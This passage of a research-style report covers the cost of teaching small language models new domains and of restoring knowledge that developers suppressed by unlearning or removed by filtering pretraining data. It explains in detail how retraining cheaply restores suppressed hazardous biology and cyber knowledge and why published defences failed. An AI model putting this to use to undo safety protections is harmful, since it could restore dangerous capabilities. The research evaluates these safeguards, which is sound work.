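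The gain was also uneven. The 7B model almost caught up in anatomy, although each anatomy score has a standard error of about four points. On the exam questions, it gained four points and remained more than 14 behind. Anatomy questions can often be answered from a single fact, while exam questions tend to describe a patient and require the model to combine several facts. The invented-friends experiment showed that small models are bad at combining facts they learned separately, so more medical text might not help much with the exam questions. This is only a guess, because the exam questions were also machine-translated, which makes them harder in other ways.

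The gain looked far larger when another language model judged it. The same team reports that the Qwen model's win rate against the 24B model rose about three and a half times. Some of the increase probably reflects the change of style, because the trained model also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

The eight-model study also included a harder test, a German selection from HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Only two of the eight models ended with higher scores than they started with. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, out of a maximum of 1, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from about 0.01. Four models ended lower, including the 4B and 8B models of the newer generation.

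These falls don't prove that the models lost medical knowledge. HealthBench also rewards careful reasoning and knowing when to refuse, which developers usually reinforce in a last stage of training that the German researchers left out. The selection had only 180 conversations, 151 of them machine-translated. However, the two models that improved on HealthBench also had the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions, so the HealthBench scores probably reflect some real differences in knowledge.

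Doll and colleagues also compared each trained model with the untrained, next larger model in its family. The smaller Qwen3 models reached about 85% of the larger model's multiple-choice accuracy, and the 4B and 8B models reached at least 92.5%. In direct comparisons of written answers, where 0.5 is a tie, training raised the 3B model's score against the 7B model only from 0.07 to 0.16. The best result was the 7B model's score against the 14B model, which rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

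Small models improve more for the same amount of computing. Measured by written answers, the smallest Qwen2.5 model improved by 63 percentage points per $10^{20}$ operations, and the 7B model by only 5. But the small model ends at a lower level, and more computing doesn't change that. For someone restoring a phone's model, the main limit is likely to be how good a model of that size can get with the available text, since the computing costs so little.

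### German or medicine?

Training on 9.5 billion tokens of German web pages improved Qwen's German as well as its medical knowledge, so the six-point gain doesn't come from medical knowledge alone. Qwen's developers had trained it on many languages, and its German was probably weaker than its English or Chinese.

Results outside medicine suggest this effect is large. After the medical training and merging, Qwen2.5 7B's score on German maths word problems rose from 48% to 66%, and Qwen3 1.7B's rose from 35% to 48%. Medical text doesn't teach arithmetic, so the models most likely became better at reading German questions or at answering in the format the test required. Averaged over several general tests, all eight merged models scored at least as high as their originals.

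BioMistral, by comparison, is a 7B model that a different group trained further on biomedical papers, mostly in English. On the German medical tests it averaged 48.2% after merging, slightly below an ordinary Mistral 7B with no medical training. The comparison is loose because BioMistral started from an older version of Mistral, but Doll and colleagues think the English corpus is the likely reason for the lower score. Medical knowledge acquired in one language may help little with questions in another.

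Yet better German alone can't explain everything. Qwen2.5 7B gained only 1.6 points on a broad German test after one pass, while two passes raised its medical average by six points. The team also ran a comparison with unfiltered German text and reports that it confirmed the value of choosing medical pages. The training probably improved both medical knowledge and general German, but there is no reliable way to separate the two gains.

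Adding English medical knowledge to a model already good at English would probably produce a smaller total gain. It's harder to say how the 3.5 billion token figure would change. If the models adjusted to German early, as they did to medical style, the facts alone may take longer to learn than the combined figure suggests.

### Other fields need different amounts

The smallest successful corpus here covers additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. Pak and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, collected 1,704 journal articles. With captions and generated examples, the text came to about 45 million tokens, less than 0.5% of the German corpus. They trained adapters in three stages, first on text, then on images, then on questions and answers, with three passes in each stage. The score of Google's Gemma 3 12B on 127 multiple-choice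 questions rose from about 88% to about 93%, or roughly six more correct answers.

This was an easy case. The field is narrow, and many of the articles describe the same few processes in different words, which provides the variety that small corpora usually lack. The model could already answer most of the questions before training, so training mainly had to strengthen facts it had partly learned. The gain was also small, at six questions.

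The same researchers also asked the 127 questions without answer options, and another language model marked the answers against a rubric. The trained 12B model scored around 15 out of 127 here, while Gemma 4 31B scored above 75. On multiple choice, the 31B model did best with no extra training. The 12B model could recognise the right answer far more often than it could produce it, so a result of 93% is weak evidence that an engineer could rely on its advice.

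This case also illustrates a limit of the operations rule, which is a good guide to GPU time only when the hardware is fast and the training program uses it well. For the 12B model and three passes over the roughly 29 million tokens of article text, the rule gives about $6\times10^{18}$ operations, only 4% of what the German 3B run needed. Yet each stage took about 36 hours on three workstation cards, or 108 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the whole German run.

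In software engineering, training on a much larger corpus produced no measurable gain. Peña and Herbold trained two of Meta's Llama models on 3.3 billion tokens of developers' discussions, bug reports and similar text, almost exactly the amount that had given the German models most of their gain. They then tested the models on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a message reports a bug. The 1B model's score went from 73.9% to 73.8%, and the 3B model's from 74.6% to 74.4%.

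There are two plausible reasons. These tasks mostly involve sorting text into categories, and the researchers fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so extra facts would have helped little. Developers' discussions are also common on the web, and Llama's pretraining data may have included plenty of them. Peña and Herbold suggest that good general training may already be enough for such tasks. The result doesn't show that the models learned no new facts from the text, because the tasks didn't test for them.

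Mathematics is at the other extreme. Qi and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of general text, then trained it on between 2 and 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, with 8 billion tokens of replay. After fine-tuning on worked problems, its accuracy rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of mathematics to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off. Including replay, the 32-billion-token run used 40 billion tokens and took about $2.4\times10^{20}$ operations. That is 1.5 times as many as the full German run, which trained a model three times the size.

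Solving problems is a skill that a model can't acquire by storing facts, which may be why it took so much more text. The starting model was also weaker than a commercial one, because its developers had trained it only on general web text and relatively little of it. A shipped device model has already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so it would have less to learn.

The same experiments tested how much replay to use. With 50 billion training tokens in all, a model trained on mathematics alone solved 19.3% of a set of school problems. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised this to 21.0%, but replacing 16 billion lowered it to 15.2%. Replacing 1.6 billion, about 3% of the total, also gave a worse result than using no replay. The researchers recommend a replay share of around 5%, although the model that scored 21.0% used 16%. These results are too irregular to support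 an exact share, but they do support using some replay.

For law, the closest evidence is a 2025 study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. Doll and colleagues report that the study's specialised models beat general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and that the advantage grew with size. The study measured how much probability the models assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how well they would advise a client.

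The tenancy law of a small country would probably be a small corpus, closer in size to the 3D printing corpus than to the German medical one. Suppose the statutes, rulings and commentaries come to 20 million tokens. Training a 3B model on them for three passes would take less than one H100-hour and cost about 2 dollars. If the model knew almost none of this law beforehand, three passes would be far too few, and the text would first need to be rewritten in many forms. Expanding it 350 times, as Yang and colleagues did with their articles, would give 7 billion tokens. Training would then cost about 250 dollars, not including the cost of the rewriting.

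## Does knowledge return quickly if it was only suppressed?

Teaching a 3-billion-parameter model a drug reference it has never seen costs about 73 dollars in computing, by the earlier estimate. If the model instead learned about the drugs in pretraining and the developer then trained it to stop showing that knowledge, a process called unlearning, an owner who wants the drug facts back starts from weights that may still contain them.

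In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining from scratch means repeating pretraining, so developers look for a change to the finished model that comes close to this result with less computation.

### What unlearning changes

One common method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. On its own this soon damages the whole model, so developers combine it with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep. The training program then minimises

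$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the two terms are the model's loss on the unwanted text and on the text to keep, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second counts. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever the unwanted topic comes up. A third simply trains the model on wrong answers, for example that the World Health Organization began in 1949 (it began in 1948).

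None of these methods requires knowing where the model stores a fact. Training succeeds once the model stops producing the fact, and disrupting one step between the question and the answer is enough to stop it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their inventors meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects. They class reversed training as removal and RMU as suppression, but they also cite findings that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression. A later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the text.

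Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the reason. At each layer, the model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, and most of its variation from text to text runs along a few directions. Unlearning mainly shifted the activity along those few directions. When the researchers trained the model again, it often reversed more than 90% of the shift there, and much less along the minor directions. They derive an approximate rule for the share of the change that $T$ steps of later training undo in direction $k$:

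$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activity along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so the exact rule may not hold, but it explains why the most obvious way to suppress a fact is also the easiest to reverse.

Experiments on much smaller models fit this account. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), the networks were simple enough for researchers to read a concept directly off the weights. Erasing a concept left a residue, and later training on unrelated material moved the weights back almost exactly along the line the erasure had taken. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether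 the model was reading a passage it had memorised. Five published unlearning methods left the classifier's accuracy at 100% on a small test model. This shows only that a trace of the passages remained, since recognising a memorised passage is easier than reproducing it.

### The split-facts test

Retraining a model on the suppressed facts can't show whether they were still there, because a model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned them again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used unlearning to suppress every fact in a list of major twentieth-century events and their years. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the events and tested it on the remaining fifth.

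Suppose the founding of the World Health Organization is in the held-out fifth, so the retraining text gives the dates of many other events but never mentions this one. If the retrained model answers 1948, it guessed, inferred the date from the other events, or drew on something already in its weights. Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, which makes inference unlikely. So if accuracy on the held-out events rises far above the 25% expected from guessing, the dates must have been in the weights all along, and retraining on the other events only reversed a general suppression of dates.

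They state the standard for true removal formally. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights whether the answer had been 1948 or 1949. The test can show that this condition fails, but it can't show that it holds. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model might hide each fact in a different place, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

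Two checks with invented people's birthdays support the reasoning. In the first, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays trained on four-fifths of them and scored at most 31.2% on the others, so learning some birthdays barely helps with the rest. In the second, the researchers deliberately hid facts in a model. They taught birthdays to the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays dropped to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays to 83%.

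The paper's headline result is that retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. More precisely, after retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts was more than 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This was true for all three methods described above, on facts from pretraining, when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

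The ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a model that had lost everything would still show a ratio of 38%, because guessing alone gives 25%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. Subtracting the 25 points from both scores leaves 32 out of 40, so about 80% of the knowledge returned. This is lower than 88%, but it still means most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

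Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the suppressed dates.

In one clear exception, the researchers taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then suppressed them, and the ratio stayed below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that facts learned in a short final stage of training sit in superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A developer may therefore be able to remove the knowledge it added last. For the same reason, studies that test unlearning on freshly taught facts, which are common because they are convenient, probably overstate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

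### Suppressed and absent knowledge compared

The split-facts test shows that knowledge remains, but it doesn't measure how much faster a model relearns that knowledge than it would learn it from scratch. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for an artificial grammar. The researchers trained a network on the full grammar, then on a version without some of its rules, until the network stopped using those rules. When they trained it on the full grammar again, it recovered most levels of the missing rules much faster than an untrained network learned them.

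The head start shrank the longer the network trained without the rules, and eventually the network relearned them no faster than the untrained network learned them. Very long training without a subject might therefore turn suppression into real loss. But these were grammatical rules in an artificial language, and a commercial developer would have to keep up such training without ruining the model's other knowledge.

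Studies of real models mostly find that suppressed knowledge returns quickly. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suppressed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model, using several variants of the approach behind RMU. Training on a small number of related examples fully restored the knowledge, while training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not. With the fewest examples, some variants still kept the knowledge suppressed. Training on one of the two fields also restored part of the other, which is hard to explain if the model had lost both. The researchers concede that their method may be "superficial masking".

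The relearning text doesn't always have to be related to the suppressed facts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that facts about the Harry Potter books returned about as well after training on meaningless filler as after training on text about the books. This conflicts with the result of Dang and colleagues, but the two groups used different unlearning methods and measured recovery differently, and either difference may explain the conflict. Yoon and colleagues also found, in tests with fictional authors, that text with similar sentence structure restored facts better than text on the same topic. This suggests that the suppression depended partly on how the questions were worded.

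In the broadest test, published in February 2026 as *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained 8-billion-parameter models, each protected by one of nine published methods. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Before retraining, the models scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio, the test of proxy knowledge in biology. After retraining at any learning rate except the lowest, all nine scored between 57% and 67%.

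At the lowest rate, the scores ranged from 31% to 61%, and one method stayed within two points of its starting score. Testing only that rate would have made this defence look successful. Test-taking tricks can inflate ordinary multiple-choice scores like these, so they may exaggerate how much biology knowledge returned. Even so, none of the nine methods reliably kept its score down.

### Defences that slow relearning

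Developers of newer methods can reply that these results describe older methods. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that earlier methods overlook the knowledge in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each token before processing it. The embedding of a word like "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter, and earlier methods leave it unchanged. Their method breaks each embedding into parts and subtracts those that belong to the unwanted topic. It changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic.

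The method was tested on 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. After relearning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 35% of questions on the suppressed topic correctly, which is not far above guessing. With earlier methods, the figure was 70% to 76%. Adding the embedding edits to two existing methods lowered relearned accuracy by 31% to 33% on the Llama model, but by only 16% to 24% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is closer to what runs on a phone.

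Embeddings could matter more in current device models, since lookup tables hold more than half of Gemma 4 E2B's parameters. Suslik and colleagues tested an older Gemma, so it's unclear whether their method would work as well on the newer design.

Xiao and colleagues took a different approach and aimed the unlearning at the minor directions that later training is slow to restore. They used the split-facts test on cyber knowledge, with these results:

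| Llama 8B model | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Best new combination | 25.9 | 31.6 |

If we subtract 25 points for guessing, about 91% of the original knowledge returned with RMU and about 20% with the new combination. The model's score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Much of the improvement came from another group's technique in the combination. When Xiao and colleagues added only their own technique to RMU, accuracy after relearning was 53.9%, almost the same as before.

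Yoon and colleagues report that rewording the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning made the facts less likely to return, at least when the later training text was harmless. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that slowed the return of facts about fictional authors, though it fell short of a model retrained without those facts.

Earlier defences also looked promising but did poorly in later tests. One trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on what it has unlearned. Rosati and colleagues found that models with this protection regained their scores at all but the lowest learning rate, and Suslik and colleagues saw no improvement from it in their experiments. Deeb and Roger tested another defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal activity on harmful topics. After a wider search over training settings,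 they fine-tuned a protected model to accuracy as good as an unprotected one's. Rosati had led the work on RepNoise, which was among the nine methods that failed in his 2026 tests.

The methods of Suslik and Xiao appeared a few months after those tests, so Rosati and colleagues could not have included them. The favourable figures come from the inventors' own experiments, as is normal for new work. Given the earlier failures, it would be unwise to rely on these figures before other groups have tested the methods under a range of training settings.

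Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for doubt. They designed a defence that slows all further training without changing the model's answers, then proved that someone who knows enough about it can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Such a defence may still prevent an owner from undoing the suppression by accident, which the researchers treat as a separate and more achievable goal.

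Poor recovery can also mean that unlearning damaged the model as a whole. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares eleven unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, but some versions that seemed to resist relearning had instead suffered general damage. Such damage may also explain a result in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), where relearned models never quite returned to their original accuracy. The gap was widest after 30% to 50% of the material had been suppressed, and unlearning on that scale could easily have harmed the rest of the model.

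### Restoring a suppressed subject on a device model

Suppose a developer suppressed harmless knowledge, such as the million drug facts, in a 3-billion-parameter model. Deeb and Roger's retraining used only a few hundred questions, so a million tokens of training is a generous estimate. At the speeds of the German medical runs, that would take about 47 seconds on one H100 and cost less than 4 cents, compared with 73 dollars for teaching the facts from scratch. A defence that made relearning a hundred times slower would raise the cost to about 3.60 dollars.

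Retraining can only bring back what the model knew before. If a small model learned just a tenth of the drug reference in pretraining, the owner can recover that tenth for a few cents but still has to teach it the rest. Most of the evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the top of the range for phones. Suppression is unlikely to hold up better in smaller models. *BLADE* (2026) tested a new suppression method and a rival on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and retraining on the suppressed facts weakened both. Those facts were about fictional authors and had been taught by fine-tuning, which should have made them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

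Suppression is still of some use on a phone, because it keeps the knowledge from people who only type questions. But it adds almost nothing to the data, computing and skill that an owner needs to restore the knowledge by training the model. When developers list the subjects missing from a device model, they should leave out any they have only applied unlearning to.

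## How much harder is it if the knowledge was filtered out before training?

A model trained on filtered data never read the drug facts, so it has no hidden knowledge of them that a few cents' worth of training could uncover. The owner has to teach the subject from new text. Published figures for how much text this takes range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million. Much of that spread exists because research groups defined recovery differently.

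### Test scores that stayed low

The largest figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They pretrained filtered models on 550 billion tokens, then trained them further on scientific papers close to the missing subject, making two passes over one collection for a total of 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods, which only suppress knowledge.

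They also trained the same models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the subject. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on proxy knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unrelated text can only bring back what the weights already hold, so this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

It's less clear how much training would fully restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens and describe their models as resistant up to that point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that this amount recovers the lost performance. The original paper doesn't support such an exact figure, and 305 million is better read as the length of the test. O'Brien and colleagues concede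 that the amount is not very large in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a short training job can run a longer one. They expect good text to be scarcer than computing.

The result also depends on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The three models that O'Brien's team used to remove guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions that O'Brien's own models answered correctly before any retraining.

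| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 that need no question | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

Oddly, the strong filter lowered scores most on the 405 questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Scores fell by 24 percentage points on those questions and by only 8.5 on the rest. Perhaps a model needs some familiarity with biological vocabulary to notice which option sounds right, and the filter removed that too. If so, retraining would probably restore the scores on those questions early, and the overall score would rise well before the model had learned much biology.

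A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers disturbed the models' internal activity to draw out answers, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but not on the harder version of the test, where the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The researchers suspect that the gain came from a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

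They did rule out one alternative explanation for the filtered models' low scores, that filtering had removed practice with exam questions as well as biology. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the 868 sounder questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

### How much a filter removes

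WMDP-Bio is of little use for small research models, which score close to chance regardless of their training data. Other groups therefore filter out an ordinary subject and measure loss on a text corpus. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medicine while trying to keep biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

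Their filter works on single tokens because medical facts turn up in passing on pages about farming or the war in Syria. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Dropping whole documents also wastes text, since only half of the tokens in documents classified as medical were actually medical. The researchers used a small classifier to mark each medical token, then tried two ways of filtering out the marked ones. In one version, the model still received them as input but was never trained to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced them.

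The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained this way scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology. The model trained with placeholders had learned only the everyday, temperature-related meaning of "cold". When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C.

The paper's best-known number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, which sounds like the price of putting medicine back. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford took the medical loss of a filtered model trained with an amount of computing $C$. They then worked out the smaller amount $C'$ with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

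$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

The largest filtered model has 1.8 billion parameters. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining it takes about $4\times10^{20}$ operations. One seven-thousandth of that is enough to train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters on 430 million tokens. The filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as badly as that much smaller model would.

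The 7,000-fold figure measures how much medical knowledge the model lacks, not how much computing it would take to restore it. Restoring it could never take 7,000 times the original computing, because anyone could repeat the whole of pretraining with the medical text left in, using only the original amount. It should take far less than that, since the filtered model was already trained on English, chemistry and biology. The two measures are easy to confuse because the caption of the paper's main chart describes the calculation the wrong way round.

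Filters in practice may remove less than this one did. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective by the same measure. They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in the error rate weakened the filter considerably, though a developer could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text.

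In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe selective gradient masking, a method designed for imperfect labels. The developer reserves a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved weights. For text labelled as harmless, the developer switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual. At the end of pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

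The method helps because it can confine the effect of unwanted text that the labels miss. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the subject to remove, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights were already the best at predicting Spanish. As the share of missed Spanish text grew, the method lost its effect more slowly than filtering did. However, the model needs more computing to learn general knowledge equally well, about 6% more in a larger test on Wikipedia.

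### Training until the losses match

These groups measured recovery by training each protected model on text from the missing subject until its corpus loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Shilov and colleagues did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the missing subject.

| Protection | Tokens to regain the unfiltered model's biology loss |
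|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filter on biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter on biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Recovering the knowledge took about six and a half times as many resources after filtering as after unlearning. Filtering out three neighbouring subjects as well increased the resources needed by only 8%, a small gain for so much lost text.

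Rathi and Radford compared their filters with the same unlearning method, on medicine. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after dropping whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after hiding medical tokens behind placeholders. Placeholders were therefore about nine times better than document filtering at slowing recovery, but over 200 times better by the compute-slowdown measure (7,000 against about 30). The gap in medical ability between two models can thus be much larger than the gap in the training needed to restore it.

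The smallest figures come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also removed medicine from educational web pages. Glarou and Jaggi dropped the most medical documents, a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on the most strongly medical of these, making the model worse at predicting them. This crude method works badly for unlearning after pretraining, but here they used it throughout pretraining.

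To test the result, they trained each finished model on medical journal articles from PubMed until it predicted other PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
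| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At 1 billion parameters, suppression during pretraining made recovery about 20 times slower than filtering alone did, and the model's loss on general text hardly changed. Its performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. The token filter did about twice as well as the document filter, a much smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford found, although Glarou and Jaggi chose the token filter's strength to keep general performance comparable across methods.

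How little a model seems to know before retraining is a poor guide to how fast it will learn. The largest unlearned model started out worse at medical questions than the one whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining. But it caught up after 0.15 million tokens of retraining, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million.

A twentyfold increase is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because training even a 3-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens costs about 8 cents at the speeds of the German medical runs.

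### Whether the cost grows with the model

Larger models learn more from each token, which might make filtering easier to undo. Rathi and Radford found that restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of pretraining as models grew, whichever protection was used, and that unlearning weakened fastest.

The same thing happens in Glarou and Jaggi's figures, but the share can be a little misleading. They gave each model about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so a model nine times larger trained on nine times as much text. The document-filtered models needed roughly the same amount of medical text at every size, between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens, so the share of pretraining fell from 0.006% to 0.0005%. With suppression during pretraining, the tokens needed rose about fivefold, still less than the ninefold growth in pretraining text.

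Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in the chains that make up proteins, much as other models predict words. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all for the same length of time. On viral proteins, the filter hurt larger models more, because filtered models improve with size more slowly than unfiltered ones. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

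Training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose steeply with size, but the researchers estimated it at only 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model. Every model had the same amount of pretraining, so larger models also needed more recovery training as a share of pretraining.

Part of that increase in computing arises because a larger model needs more operations for each token. Dividing the reported operations by model size suggests that the amount of training data needed rose two- to fourfold between 150 and 650 million parameters. It may not have risen at all between 650 million and 3 billion, because the researchers tested the largest model only a few times during retraining and their estimate for it is therefore a wide range.

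So the two trends conflict less than they seem to. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed a constant amount of text as pretraining grew, while the protein models needed more data at first, with pretraining held constant. Neither result suggests that filtering a larger device model would make the missing subject hard to restore.

### Why the figures differ three-thousandfold

O'Brien's filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 1 billion parameters caught up after 0.10 million tokens. Both groups removed documents from web text and then trained on scientific papers. The larger model had more pretraining, but even as shares of pretraining, the token counts (about 0.055% and 0.0005%) differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

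A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. A language model can't learn medicine from that many tokens of journal articles, because it needs to see each fact stated many times. The filtered model must have matched the unfiltered one in some other way.

The most likely explanation is that the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, but Glarou and Jaggi tested it on journal articles. Journal articles have their own style, with standard section headings, terse statistics and many abbreviations. The filtered model, unlike the unfiltered one, trained on such articles and soon picked up that style, just as the German medical models had learned a professional style before the facts.

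Some invented numbers show how this can hide ignorance. Suppose that 90% of the tokens in a journal article depend on style and 10% on medical facts. The unfiltered model has a loss of 2.4 on the style tokens and 4.0 on the fact tokens. After a little retraining, the filtered model has 2.3 and 4.9. Their overall losses are

$$0.9 \times 2.4 + 0.1 \times 4.0 = 2.56 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 2.3 + 0.1 \times 4.9 = 2.56.$$

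By corpus loss the filtered model has recovered, although it is much worse at every token that carries a fact.

Glarou and Jaggi's longer runs give some direct support for this. They continued training their two largest sizes well past the point where the losses matched, to 0.08% of pretraining, or roughly 16 million tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model. By then both the filtered model and the one suppressed during pretraining had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed, but the suppressed model was worse than the filtered one at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. So matching on PubMed didn't mean the two models had equal medical knowledge, though the comparison rests on one retraining run per model.

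Corpus loss can't be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also used it and needed 85 million tokens, even though their model was a quarter of the size and had far less to relearn. But their model had already learned to write like an encyclopaedia from Wikipedia's articles on subjects such as history and geography, and its target was the loss of an unfiltered model that had also trained on Wikipedia. If the retraining text also came from Wikipedia, the model couldn't close the gap by learning the style and had to learn biology. In that case, 85 million tokens would be the better measure of how much retraining it takes to undo a filter, at least for a small model.

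The difficulty also depends on how much the unfiltered model has learned. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text has learned little medicine, so its filtered counterpart has little to catch up on. O'Brien's unfiltered model was trained on more than 25 times as much text, including many academic papers at the end of training.

| Filtered language model | Sign of recovery | Tokens of retraining | Share of pretraining |
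|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, biology proxies | Test answers | Resistant up to about 305 million | 0.055% |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Loss on the same kind of text | 85 million | Perhaps 2% |
| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Loss on a different kind of text | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The 2% figure is based on O'Brien's count of 3.7 billion tokens for English Wikipedia and the assumption that the Wikipedia model was trained on about one pass through it. The models in the table differ in size and subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the test. A proper experiment would retrain one filtered model and record both its loss on several kinds of text and its answers to factual questions.

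### What slow recovery proves

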